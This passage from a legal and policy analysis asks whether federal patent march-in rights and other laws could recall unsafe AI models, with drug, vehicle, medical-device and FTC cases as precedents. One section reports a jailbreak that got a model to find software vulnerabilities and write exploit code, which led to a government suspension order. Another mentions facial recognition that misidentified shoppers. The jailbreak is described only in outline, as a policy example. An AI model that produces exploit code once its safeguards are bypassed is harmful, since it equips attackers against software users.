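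The patients also objected that HHS was treating its own rules as an obstacle outside its control. DeGiulio (2010), writing on a patent law blog, reports that they planned to argue on appeal that HHS controlled both NIH and FDA, and that FDA's rules blocked other manufacturers. The department could perhaps have coordinated the two agencies better, but it could hardly have waived proof of safety for a replacement drug in a shortage that began with contamination.

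Knowledge Ecology International concluded from the refusal that a patent licence does not open the market to a competitor that must repeat years of trials because it cannot rely on the original company's test data. AI developers' weights and training data are similar assets. A firm that used a march-in licence to build a corrected chest-scan model would probably also need FDA clearance before hospitals could use it.

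The patients' lawsuit also failed. Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed it in November 2013 because the patients lacked standing, meaning that they had not shown the kind of injury and remedy that lets a federal court hear a case. The court also said that under the drug laws FDA could seek an injunction against violations, seize the products involved or revoke a product's approval, but could not make a company produce more of a drug.

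FDA could therefore remove an unsafe drug, and NIH could let another company make Genzyme's drug, but neither could order Genzyme to fill the shortage. The consent decree, which committed Genzyme to fixing its plant, came closest to an ordered repair. The government obtained it by enforcing drug safety law, without using its rights in the patent.

The patients had no clear way to challenge the march-in decision. *The Catch-22 of Bayh-Dole March-In Rights* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2016) observes that patent owners can appeal when an agency marches in, but that people whose petitions fail seemingly cannot. Someone injured by a federally funded AI model would face the same imbalance. Patients later sought compensation from Genzyme. In February 2024, Judge Kayatta of the federal appeals court in Boston was still considering whether more than two dozen people had sued too late (Kayatta, 2024).

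### What NIH obtained from Mount Sinai and Genzyme

NIH got more from the owner, Mount Sinai, by negotiating than it could have got from a licence. It required Mount Sinai to report each month on the supply of Fabrazyme. According to NIH, Mount Sinai and Genzyme reported from January 2011 to December 2012 on progress in ending the shortage and how Genzyme was dividing the drug among patients. They also had to tell NIH within two business days if anyone asked for a licence.

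Mount Sinai made a larger concession over Replagal. It was suing Shire in Europe for infringing a related patent, and promised NIH that it would not pursue an injunction against Replagal while Fabrazyme was scarce. On 18 January 2011 a German court ruled for Mount Sinai and ordered Shire to destroy or surrender the infringing products. The next day Mount Sinai's lawyer told Shire that Mount Sinai would not enforce the injunction before the end of September. Mount Sinai later extended the delay to the end of the year, and in May 2012 it gave Shire a licence for Europe, as Cassedy and Love record.

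The German order was the closest thing to a recall in these cases because it required a company to destroy or hand over goods. It was based on a private owner's patent rights and had nothing to do with safety. If Mount Sinai had enforced it, German patients could have lost a drug they needed while the alternative was in short supply. As with CellPro, NIH used its influence to keep a product available.

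### Threats made by agencies

Agencies have also raised march-in without a petition. In 2001 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin owned important patents on human embryonic stem cells. HHS used the possibility of march-in to obtain an open licence to them, according to Knowledge Ecology International. That September NIH announced a research agreement with WiCell, the foundation's stem cell institute.

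The agreement also covered access to the cells. March-in could have given researchers permission to use the patented invention, but it could not have made WiCell send them cells. An agency could try the same approach with a university's AI model and ask for the weights as part of a settlement. But there is little evidence that march-in produced the stem cell agreement, and WiCell had its own reasons to want federally funded scientists working with its cells.

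In 2006 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention threatened to license patents on reverse genetics, a technique for building modified viruses from genetic material. Vaccine makers needed it to prepare for avian flu. The threat fits the health-or-safety ground well, because more manufacturers could help meet an identifiable need. Knowledge Ecology International records the threat but does not mention any concession.

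The third threat was much broader. On 8 August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard's president, Alan Garber, that the department was starting the march-in process. Lutnick threatened to license Harvard's patents to others or take title to them. According to IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025), he alleged that Harvard had not disclosed inventions or elected title in time, had not followed the preference for American industry, and had not taken effective steps towards practical application. He did not allege that any product was unsafe.

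Lutnick told Harvard to list every patent from federally funded research and prove that it had complied with the Act. *March-In Rights Revisited*, an analysis by the law firm Quarles, reports that the deadline was 5 September, four weeks later, and notes that universities already report much of this information through a federal database. An agency looking for a missed disclosure, as in *Campbell Plastics*, would start with a very similar request.

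JD Supra's *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?* points out that the letter did not follow the required notice and informal consultation steps. Commerce could say that the letter was only the first notice, but Lutnick had written as though the process had already begun. Commerce would also probably need other agencies' help to march in on most of the patents, because Section 203 gives that power to the agency that funded the invention, and most federal money for Harvard's research comes from other agencies, especially NIH.

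Many observers suspected a political motive. The Trump administration had frozen Harvard's federal funding that April in a dispute over antisemitism and other matters, and Harvard was suing. Lisa Ouellette, a Stanford law professor quoted by the news site Higher Ed Dive, was among those observers and saw no clear legal theory behind the threat. She also doubted that it was an effective punishment, because many universities make no money from their patents. Justin Mendoza of Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, who supports march-in for overpriced or scarce drugs, thought the letter lacked specifics and looked like an abuse of the Act.

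Groups that defend patent owners warned of damage well beyond Harvard. Brian O'Shaughnessy, who chairs the Bayh-Dole Coalition, told Higher Ed Dive that the threat made it riskier for companies to license university technology developed with federal money. These groups have an interest in keeping march-in rare, and nobody seems to have measured any effect on licensing. But the worry is plausible, because a company with an exclusive licence from a university can lose its exclusivity over a dispute it had no part in.

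There is no public report that Commerce had ordered a licence or taken title to any Harvard patent by December 2026. The wider dispute was still in court that autumn. Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) describes how the government tried in October to reinstate its termination of the university's grants.

### Withdrawal and bargaining power

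Nobody in these twelve cases asked an agency to take a product off the market. Most petitioners wanted a lower price or a licence for themselves, and the remaining cases concerned supply or Harvard's compliance with the Act.

| What the petitioner or agency sought | Cases | What the owner conceded |
|---|---|---|
| A lower price | Norvir (twice), Xalatan, Xtandi (twice) | Abbott reversed its Norvir price rise for federal programmes |
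| A licence for a company or for researchers | CellPro, Ventana, Berkeley HeartLab, Wisconsin stem cells | Ventana and stem cell researchers obtained licences, and Hopkins delayed an injunction |
| More of a medicine or vaccine | Fabrazyme, avian flu | Mount Sinai gave monthly reports and held back an injunction |
| Compliance with the terms of federal funding | Harvard | None known |
| Withdrawal of a product | None | None |

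A 2017 request about the multiple sclerosis drug Zinbryta did involve a right of termination, but the drug's withdrawal over safety problems came later.

The concessions suggest that march-in gives an agency some bargaining power even when it is unlikely to march in. The evidence is not conclusive, because Abbott was also facing public anger over its price rise, and much of the account comes from campaigners who wanted agencies to use their rights more. But Mount Sinai put its promise about Replagal in writing to NIH and in April 2011 cited it as a reason not to reopen the case, so it evidently took the possibility of march-in seriously.

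The owners gave up fairly little. Abbott could keep its higher price for everyone outside the federal programmes. Hopkins and Mount Sinai delayed injunctions but kept their patents. A recall would be a much greater burden, because the developer would have to stop distributing its own product and perhaps pay for a repair. A developer that knew how these cases ended might reasonably decide to wait.

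An agency's leverage would also depend on the developer's business. Suppose a university spin-off sells access to a hosted model and depends on an exclusive licence to a funded patent. An agency with a credible case for march-in could offer to leave the exclusivity alone if the company withdrew a faulty version. The company might accept, especially if the fault was embarrassing and a repaired version was nearly ready. A laboratory that has already published its weights and lets anyone use its patents has no exclusivity to protect, so march-in threats would often be weakest against developers of open-weight models.

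Lutnick's letter to Harvard, which made a blanket demand for information, may make bargaining over safety harder. A university that received a march-in threat about a dangerous model might suspect that the agency had another motive, and send the matter to its lawyers before its engineers had examined the fault. An agency could reduce this suspicion by using its first letter to name the patent and the faulty version and share its test results.

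An agency could more realistically demand reports than withdrawal. Mount Sinai sent its first monthly report on 3 January 2011, about a month after NIH refused the petition. An agency could ask an AI developer for similar reports on accidents, progress on a repair and which customers still use the faulty version. A developer could supply most of this for a hosted model, but would know little about downloaded copies.

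## Why agencies almost never used march-in

NIH gave legal reasons whenever it refused to march in, but its refusal letters may omit other influences on its decisions. Treasure, Avorn and Kesselheim (2015) looked for these influences in *Do March-In Rights Ensure Access to Medical Products Arising From Federally Funded Research?* They read the Act's legislative history and the records of NIH's hearings on petitions, then interviewed 12 experts on march-in. NIH had fully reviewed and refused five petitions by then. Some of the experts thought NIH's reluctance showed the system was working as intended, while others thought the system needed reform.

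GAO's *Federal Research* (2009) examined why the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA and NIH were reluctant to use march-in. Together, these agencies accounted for 89% of federal research funding in 2006. Their officials, and people who license inventions for universities, gave four reasons. They feared march-in would scare off investors, and they thought the procedure was slow. They also said that many products involved patents from several owners, and that a new licensee might lack the know-how of the old one.

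Twelve interviews can't show how common a view is, and the officials in GAO's study were explaining their own agencies' inaction. But the two studies and later patent counts suggest six causes: products on sale already met the legal test, other patents blocked competitors, the process took too long, the deciding agency was also the funder, records of federal funding were incomplete, and wider use of the power met political resistance.

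### Two readings of the refusals

The Bayh-Dole Coalition and its allies regard march-in as a narrow backstop, so they see its non-use as a sign that the Act works. Virginia Bio, a biotechnology trade group, writes that Congress allowed march-in "only under very limited circumstances" and that NIH was right to reject every petition about price. It quotes Senator Bayh's explanation that the power mainly addressed a fear that companies would license university technologies "to suppress them". *Comment by 22 Scholars and Former Officials on Bayh Dole Guidance Framework* (2024), published by C-IP2, a patent policy centre at George Mason University, argues that section 203 never mentions prices and so gives agencies no authority to lower them.

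Knowledge Ecology International believes that agencies had the power to act on price and refused to use it. Its argument depends on the words "reasonable terms" in the definition of practical application. Campaigners say an owner is not offering a drug on reasonable terms if patients cannot afford it. Kesselheim took a similar view of the law in a 2017 talk about the interview study, citing a Senate committee report which said agencies could march in to ensure that "no adverse effects result from retention of patent rights". Jack Corrigan and Vikram Venkatram made the policy case in an opinion piece, which CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, summarised in *Trump Should Not Abandon March-In Rights*. They argued that ignoring price would give companies "near-total control" over how the public benefits from inventions it paid for.

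The refusals can't settle this argument because both sides would have predicted them. A petition that clearly met one of the four grounds would be a better test, and the Fabrazyme petition came closest. NIH accepted that patients had an unmet need but thought a licence would not end the shortage. Defenders and critics can still disagree about whether that reason was sensible or an excuse.

The choice between the readings matters less for a recall than one might expect, because neither side thinks march-in lets an agency withdraw anything. Most petitions concerned price, so the refusals are good evidence of how agencies treat expensive products but not of how they would treat dangerous ones.

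### Products already on sale

NIH probably refused most price-based petitions because it considered the legal test of practical application met once a company was selling a drug widely. Xtandi is the most telling case because some of the usual obstacles were absent. *Using Bayh-Dole Act March-In Rights to Lower US Drug Prices* (Ouellette and Sampat, 2024) reports that federal grants had supported the research behind all three of the drug's patents. NIH still refused to march in, even though a manufacturer had offered to supply the drug cheaply.

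Under the non-use ground, this obstacle would apply fully to a popular AI model. Senator Bayh's explanation further weakens an agency's case for a recall, because Congress was worried about companies that shelved inventions, and a recall would take an invention out of use.

The health-or-safety ground leaves more room for a recall. In 2004 NIH reasoned that march-in would not meet any unmet need for Norvir and Xalatan, because doctors were already prescribing them widely. That reasoning suits drugs that FDA has found safe and effective, but wide use of a faulty model exposes more people to the fault. An agency could therefore treat an unsafe model differently without contradicting NIH. It would be the first to try, and GAO notes that no court has clarified what the march-in provisions mean. The Senate report's phrase about adverse effects would probably not help much, because a model that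 gives dangerous instructions does so no matter who holds the patent.

### Patents outside the government's reach

To sell a generic drug, a company must have permission to use every unexpired patent on it or defeat the patents it lacks permission for. March-in can supply permission only for patents under the Bayh-Dole Act. Ouellette and Sampat counted how often that would be enough. They examined all 9,860 patents that appeared between 1985 and 2023 in the Orange Book, FDA's list of patents on approved drugs. They searched for federal funding in the patents' text, later corrections, NIH's grants database and a government patent register, and checked the remaining university patents by hand. They separated out patents on inventions from the government's own laboratories, which march-in does not cover.

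| Group of drugs | Drugs | At least one Bayh-Dole patent | Only Bayh-Dole patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New active ingredients approved 1985–2022 | 883 | 68 (8%) | 18 (2%) |
| All drugs with patents listed 1985–2023 | 2,832 | 142 (5%) | 38 (1%) |
| Drugs with patents listed in October 2023 | 1,213 | 41 (3%) | 14 (1%) |

Fifty of the 883 new drugs had both Bayh-Dole and other patents. March-in could still speed up competition for a drug like this if the Bayh-Dole patent were the last to expire, but that was true of only six. Across all 50, the other patents lasted almost six years longer on average.

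Government researchers found a similar mixture. According to GAO, *An Examination of March-in Rights and Drug Products with Government-Interest Patents* (Holtkamp, Oliver and Scott, 2024) identified 63 drug products with an unexpired patent that disclosed federal support. Fifty of those products also had patents that disclosed no federal support.

In *KEI Comment 2*, Schouten, Cassedy and Love (2024) accept that mixed patents are common but argue that agencies can use march-in alongside other federal rights. Some of the other patents may also be weak. For example, a patent on a drug's coating or dosage is easier to defeat in court than one on its active ingredient. Ouellette and Sampat allow for this but find that even if every such patent were struck down, march-in would matter for only 41 of the 1,213 drugs in the latest list. Their count leaves out biologic drugs such as Fabrazyme, for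 which they expect the share to be even smaller. So march-in could never have done much to lower drug prices in general, though this does not explain why NIH refused to use it on Xtandi.

Nobody can do the same count for AI because developers do not have to list the patents that cover a model. GAO found that 129,643 US patents filed from 2000 to 2024 disclosed federal support, and 13,720 of these involved computer technology. It found no studies of how many patents cover a typical product outside the drug industry.

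A firm that wants to offer a repaired model is probably hindered less by patents than by not having the original weights and training data. Scientific American's *Lower Drug Costs Are Just a Federal License Away* makes a similar point about drugs, where a competitor may lack the know-how or the proprietary cell lines. Divided ownership would still complicate march-in. In 2009, NIH officials told GAO about a genome test that used 17 patents from 13 organisations. They said they could not possibly decide to march in on one patent while the test depended on the other 16. A model that combines one company's base model with a university's training method and a third party's data would raise the same difficulty.

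Mixed patents are much less of a problem for an agency that wants to stop a product. A competitor needs permission under every patent that covers a product to sell it, but a patent owner can block the product with just one valid patent that covers it. Of the 883 new drugs, march-in could have opened 18 to competitors, while the holders of the Bayh-Dole patents could in principle have blocked 68. If the government took title to one patent on a model's architecture, it could try to enforce that patent even if companies owned all the others.

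### Delay

The four march-in reviews that GAO examined in 2009 took 5 to 30 months. NIH officials thought march-in would be of limited use in an emergency because the government could act faster under its separate power to use any patent for its own purposes.

GAO describes a 30-month review that matches the Ventana case, but its account differs from Knowledge Ecology International's. GAO reports that the Energy Department decided not to march in, partly because it found the terms of the exclusive licence fair. If GAO is right, fear of march-in probably did less to help Ventana get its licence than the settlement alone suggests.

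Delay can also give agencies a reason to refuse march-in, so a patent owner improves its position by dragging out a case. The December 2023 draft framework would have let agencies count it against march-in if the proceedings, appeals and further development would use up much of the patent's remaining life. HHS gave a similar reason for its decision on Xtandi, whose patents expire between May 2026 and August 2027.

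With AI, the patent would usually outlast the model, but it might not have been granted by the time the agency needed it. In 2009 the Patent Office took almost 44 months on average to grant patents on software and communications inventions, and nobody can infringe a patent before it issues. At that speed, a developer could release a model, gain millions of users and replace the model before the agency had anything to license.

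NIH refused the Fabrazyme petition partly because any new manufacturer of the drug needed years of trials. Most AI products would avoid this delay because they need no approval before sale, so a competitor with enough computing power could offer a repaired model in months. Medical models, like the one that reads chest scans, are an exception.

### Agencies that judge their own partners

The agency that decides whether to march in also chose the project, paid for it and may want to work with the same university again. Kesselheim concluded that NIH was "ill-equipped" to handle a march-in petition and that the agency worried about discouraging companies from developing its research. Officials at NIST, which had recently taken over responsibility for the Bayh-Dole rules, told GAO for the 2009 study that nobody in their office had any experience with march-in.

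It is hard to prove that partnership, rather than the law, decided any case. Informal talks sometimes worked, which also gave officials a practical reason to prefer them. In the early 1990s, one of two defence contractors in a patent dispute raised the possibility of petitioning the Defense Department to march in. The department talked to both companies and then withdrew, and the companies settled the dispute themselves. An NIH official told GAO that the agency often got results just by joining a discussion, without mentioning march-in. Energy Department officials saw little value in threatening to march in, because their contractors already wanted to sell their inventions and no agency had ever marched in.

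This cause would probably be stronger with AI. Under the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department supplies data and computing power, and its laboratories may own part of the resulting models. If officials found one of these models dangerous, they would be criticising their own programme. But a funder has reasons to act on a hazard that don't apply to a high price. The public may blame the department for injuries caused by a model it paid for, and the department's scientists can test the model themselves. However, those reasons favour a quiet repair over a public order, and a quiet repair would not reach downloaded copies.

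Congress could give the decision to someone other than the funding agency, one of the options the Congressional Research Service listed in 2016. The case for this is stronger when the concern is safety than when it is price. A grants office knows something about markets and licences, but it seldom has staff who can tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

### Missing records of federal funding

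An agency cannot march in on an invention if it doesn't know that it paid for the research. NIH's grants database listed 100 of the patents on new drugs that Ouellette and Sampat studied, and 24 of those did not mention federal support when they issued. The owners corrected all but one, sometimes many years later. A patent on the leukaemia drug Gleevec, filed in 2003, did not acknowledge federal support until 2019. The Patent Office publishes corrections as images, so the researchers had to digitise the corrections for 3,142 patents before they could search them. NIH's database also omitted 64 patents that did acknowledge federal support, most of them from NIH grants.

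Agencies also did little to look for march-in candidates. Officials told GAO in 2009 that they relied on competitors, interest groups and the news to identify them. NIH alone had made 50,980 awards to 2,606 institutions in the previous fiscal year, and an invention could take 14 years to become a drug. GAO later found that the Energy Department had difficulty monitoring how contractors used the inventions it funded. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026) still describes inconsistent requirements across agencies and occasional incomplete entries in iEdison, the database through which recipients report inventions. In March 2026 NIST published a sample form to show recipients what to include.

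Poor records may help explain why there were so few petitions. But poor records did not cause the refusals, because petitioners chose products whose federal funding they could document.

Government rights would probably be harder to trace in AI models than in patents. A patent has a place for a statement of federal support, but a weights file has none unless someone adds it, and the next person to fine-tune the model can leave it out. The public cannot search iEdison, so a hospital that discovered a dangerous fault could not look up whether an agency had rights in the model. The Energy Department's new agreements should produce better records, but only for models built under them.

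Missing records could help an agency, because an audit of its AI grants might find an undisclosed invention to which it could take title. The agency could also consider inventions that recipients disclosed but did not want to own. GAO found that recipients declined title to about 21% of inventions from fiscal years 2020 to 2024, most often because they saw little commercial potential. A laboratory that planned to give its model away might also decline title, and the agency could then apply for the patent itself if it acted before the filing deadline.

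### The fight over price

The dispute over the draft framework shows how much resistance agencies meet when they try to widen march-in. In January 2021, at the end of the first Trump administration, NIST proposed a rule that would have barred march-in based only on price. The proposal drew more than 81,000 comments, and NIST dropped the provision after an executive order from President Biden. Officials from ten agencies then worked on guidance that let agencies consider price as one factor among several.

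NIST's December 2023 guidance was cautious. It would not have bound any agency, and it did not define an unreasonable price. Only two of its eight scenarios, one about face masks and one about water purification, treated price as a reason to march in. None of the three about drug development did, although drug prices had caused most of the argument.

GAO analysed 51,762 of the 51,873 public comments on the draft and found that 91% supported it. That figure overstates the breadth of support, because 98% of the comments followed one of nine templates, and a single template accounted for 42,587. Of the 1,022 comments that did not follow a template, 64% supported the draft. All 52 universities that commented opposed it.

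Despite this much support, NIST had not finalized the draft as of December 2025 and had no timeline for doing so. Some officials at the agencies that helped write it objected to including price. NIST revised the draft after the comments, and again in August 2024 after more objections and suggestions from within the government. It then concluded that agencies and outside groups did not agree enough, and the new administration had different priorities.

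The universities' main argument was that companies would stop licensing federally funded inventions if the government might later interfere. Twenty-nine of them said this directly, and 32 were particularly worried about startups and small businesses. There is little evidence of this effect. None of the officials GAO interviewed in 2009 knew of a researcher who had turned down federal money because of march-in. Executives at two biotechnology firms said investors cared far more about whether a product would work. After one Energy Department funding notice, 60 small businesses called to ask about march-in, and the overwhelming majority still applied. But no agency had ever used march-in, so these companies' reactions can't show what would happen after the first use, especially one that looked arbitrary.

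Opponents also cite a reasonable-pricing clause that NIH included in research agreements with companies from 1989 to 1995. NIH dropped it because it thought the clause was keeping companies away. Kesselheim doubts that this experience still applies, because drug companies now depend more on ideas from publicly funded research. His argument would be weaker for large AI developers, which do much of their own research and could refuse federal money, but stronger for a university spin-off or a company that needs the government's scientific data.

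Some of this resistance would carry over to a safety recall. Twenty-seven universities warned that the draft would affect industries beyond drugs, and other commenters mentioned computing. The Act still has active defenders, including Allen (2026), who in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* called it "a profoundly bad idea" to manage federally funded research like a government venture fund. Goodwin expects companies to fight any price-based march-in vigorously in court, and a developer facing the loss of its main product would have at least as much reason to sue.

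But the objection to price control is less persuasive against a recall. Companies feared that officials would reduce the profits on products that worked, under an undefined standard. If an agency published its safety tests in advance, developers could check their models before release, and investors would have less to fear from a rule that applied only to models that failed.

Using march-in for a safety recall would start with less support than using it to lower drug prices. Most of the comments in favour of the draft came from people worried about the price of medicines, and campaigners had spent two decades building that support. Nobody has organised a similar campaign to use march-in against unsafe products, so an agency that tried it could face opposition from universities and patent owners with almost no allies.

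## How unsafe products and AI models have been withdrawn in practice

In September 2017, Knowledge Ecology International (KEI) asked White House and HHS officials to use the government's rights in Zinbryta, a multiple sclerosis drug sold by Biogen and AbbVie. Less than six months later, the companies withdrew it worldwide because it could cause fatal immune reactions. Of the products on KEI's list of Bayh-Dole cases, only Zinbryta left the market over safety, and patent rights played no visible part in its withdrawal.

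KEI (2017) complained that the price was three to four times higher in the United States than in other rich countries. Because the companies held an exclusive patent licence from NIH, KEI could propose another remedy besides march-in and the government-use licence. It explains that the government can terminate a licence to a patent it owns. Termination is closer to a stop order than march-in is, because a company that loses its licence can no longer lawfully make what the patent covers. But the grounds for termination that 35 U.S.C. 209 requires in such licences concern matters like failure to bring the invention into use and antitrust violations, and don't include dangerous side effects.

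The withdrawal of the multiple sclerosis medicine Zinbryta (daclizumab) began with reports of injured patients. On 26 February 2018 the European Commission asked for a review under Article 20 of Regulation 726/2004, which governs medicines authorised for the whole EU. Biogen told the authorities on 1 March that it would give up its authorisation and start a recall itself, according to *EMA recommends immediate recall of the multiple sclerosis medicine Zinbryta (Daclizumab)*, a notice from the German regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut. KEI's *Timeline regarding Bayh-Dole royalty-free requests* dates the public announcement to 2 March.

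European regulators continued anyway. EMA, the EU's medicines agency, recommended an immediate suspension and recall after 12 reports of serious inflammatory brain disorders, three of them fatal. The Commission made the suspension legally binding on 8 March, ten days after it asked for the review. In the United States, the FDA announced the companies' voluntary withdrawal on 14 March, according to the drug-safety newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills.

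Biogen withdrew the drug before regulators required it to, but the review had already started and the company probably expected to lose its authorisation. Hospitals and pharmacies then returned their stock. EMA also told doctors to keep monitoring former patients, because the reactions could begin several months after treatment stopped. Terminating the patent licence would not have brought back the stock or led doctors to monitor former patients.

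### How a vehicle recall works

American vehicle law has a well-developed recall system that applies regardless of who paid for the technology. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a manufacturer that decides its cars have a safety-related defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days. The manufacturer must normally write to owners within 60 days and offer to repair the car, replace it or refund the price. The remedy is free for cars up to 15 years old.

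NHTSA can detect a defect before the manufacturer admits it. Drivers can complain to the agency directly, and since 2000 manufacturers have had to send it regular data on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims. If a pattern appears, the agency investigates and usually asks for a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can make an initial decision, hear from the manufacturer and the public, and then order a recall, which the manufacturer can challenge in court. Few disputes get that far because most manufacturers recall the cars themselves, often under pressure from the agency.

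After a recall, a car manufacturer must report how many cars it has repaired. GAO found in 2011 that, on average, about 65% of the cars in recalls between 2000 and 2008 were repaired, even though repairs are free and manufacturers can get owners' names and addresses from state registration records. A developer trying to recall open weights would have no such records.

Software updates can reach far more cars. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the repair over the air. The following April, NHTSA began investigating whether the repair worked, after updated cars had crashed. An agency that recalls a hosted AI model would face the same problem, because it could update every copy in a day without fixing the fault.

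The chest-scan model from the earlier example would probably count as a medical device, which has its own recall law. Under 21 U.S.C. 360h, if FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause death or serious harm, it must order the company to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals to stop using it. The company can have an informal hearing within ten days, and FDA can then add a recall to the order. FDA may not order hospitals to return a device if removing it would be riskier than leaving it in place.

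These laws cover a model when it is part of a car or a medical device. A general-purpose model fits neither category, and when US officials wanted to stop one in 2026, they used export law.

### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was intended for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

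The order came after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. With it, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same flaws.

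Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic was testing a claim against its own product, so outsiders have reason to want independent tests. But the government published no evidence that the jailbreak was worse than Anthropic said.

Commerce eased the order in stages. On 26 June it let listed organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. In its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that Mythos came back for roughly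 100 vetted US institutions.

Anthropic repaired the system around the model by training a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks.

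This episode had almost everything a recall needs, though there was doubt about whether a serious defect existed. Someone reported a fault, an agency identified the models and ordered action, the developer reached every user at once, and a repair followed. The episode took nineteen days, far less than any march-in review on record. Commerce did not claim any rights in the models.

### The legal basis for the June order

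Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often sent such letters privately to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The Anthropic letter was far broader, covering foreigners everywhere. According to Lawfare, it was also the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

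Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that the letter cited. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the Export Administration Regulations, lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support for that concern, but says it is unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person in the world on these grounds.

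It is unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. When a user in Paris queries the model, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulations control the "release" of technology, and that Commerce has usually understood this to mean handing over something like source code. Commerce also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

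Commerce's best reply is that a rival could obtain the technology without seeing the weights by training its own model on the original model's answers (distillation). The essay compares this with reverse engineering. Someone who receives a finished program can sometimes reconstruct its source code, but the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States does not cover finished programs. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to Commerce and considers the legal framework plausible on its face. He thinks export law fits the weights best, but a control limited to them would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

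No court has decided whether a developer must obey such an order. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American customer, asked a federal court on 23 June to vacate the order. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane, records that it dropped the suit once access returned. Commerce could therefore send a similar letter again, and the next developer would not know whether it had to obey.

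### The price of improvisation

The order was fast because it skipped the steps that slow other recalls. Commerce held no hearing, published no test results and set no standard for repaired models. Maldonado argues that the settlement didn't fill these gaps because the two sides negotiated it through private letters. Even members of Congress had to rely on "publicly available accounts" to describe the order in a letter to Commerce (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

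Export law also targeted the wrong people. Commerce said it was concerned about foreigners, but a jailbreak works the same way for an American criminal, and the only practical way to comply was to cut off everyone. British lawmakers noted that hospitals were among Fable's users when access ended. A safety statute could have required something narrower, such as blocking requests for exploit code while Anthropic improved its filters.

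The politics made the order harder to trust. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after their dispute over safeguards, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company it disliked. The threat to Harvard's patents had raised the same suspicion. The Center for American Progress also points out that an executive order issued only ten days before the decision had said it did not create any mandatory licensing for new models.

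Some users may also have moved to models that no American agency can switch off. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that anyone could run it without worrying about borders. The order helped Z.ai market the model but did not cause its release, since Z.ai must have trained it well before June. Maldonado adds that companies may share less about their vulnerabilities if doing so can lead to a shutdown.

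Even so, an agency should not have to wait months. If the jailbreak had let thousands of people attack hospitals, nineteen days offline would have been a minor harm by comparison. Maldonado would normally give the developer a fixed period to repair the fault before regulators escalate, except when there is a credible risk of catastrophe. The medical device law offers a better template for that exception, because it lets FDA stop distribution first and gives the company a hearing within ten days. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a fair and transparent statute. Congress had not passed such a statute by December 2026. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had not published its own framework for advanced models by October either.

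### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can make a company destroy a model, usually because of how the company got its data. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled users about facial recognition and kept photos after people closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and any models it had developed with them. The FTC reached a similar settlement in 2022 over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission.

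The 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was closer to a safety recall. Its stores used facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and employees followed and searched some of them. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using the technology for security for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built from them, and to tell third parties that had received them to do the same.

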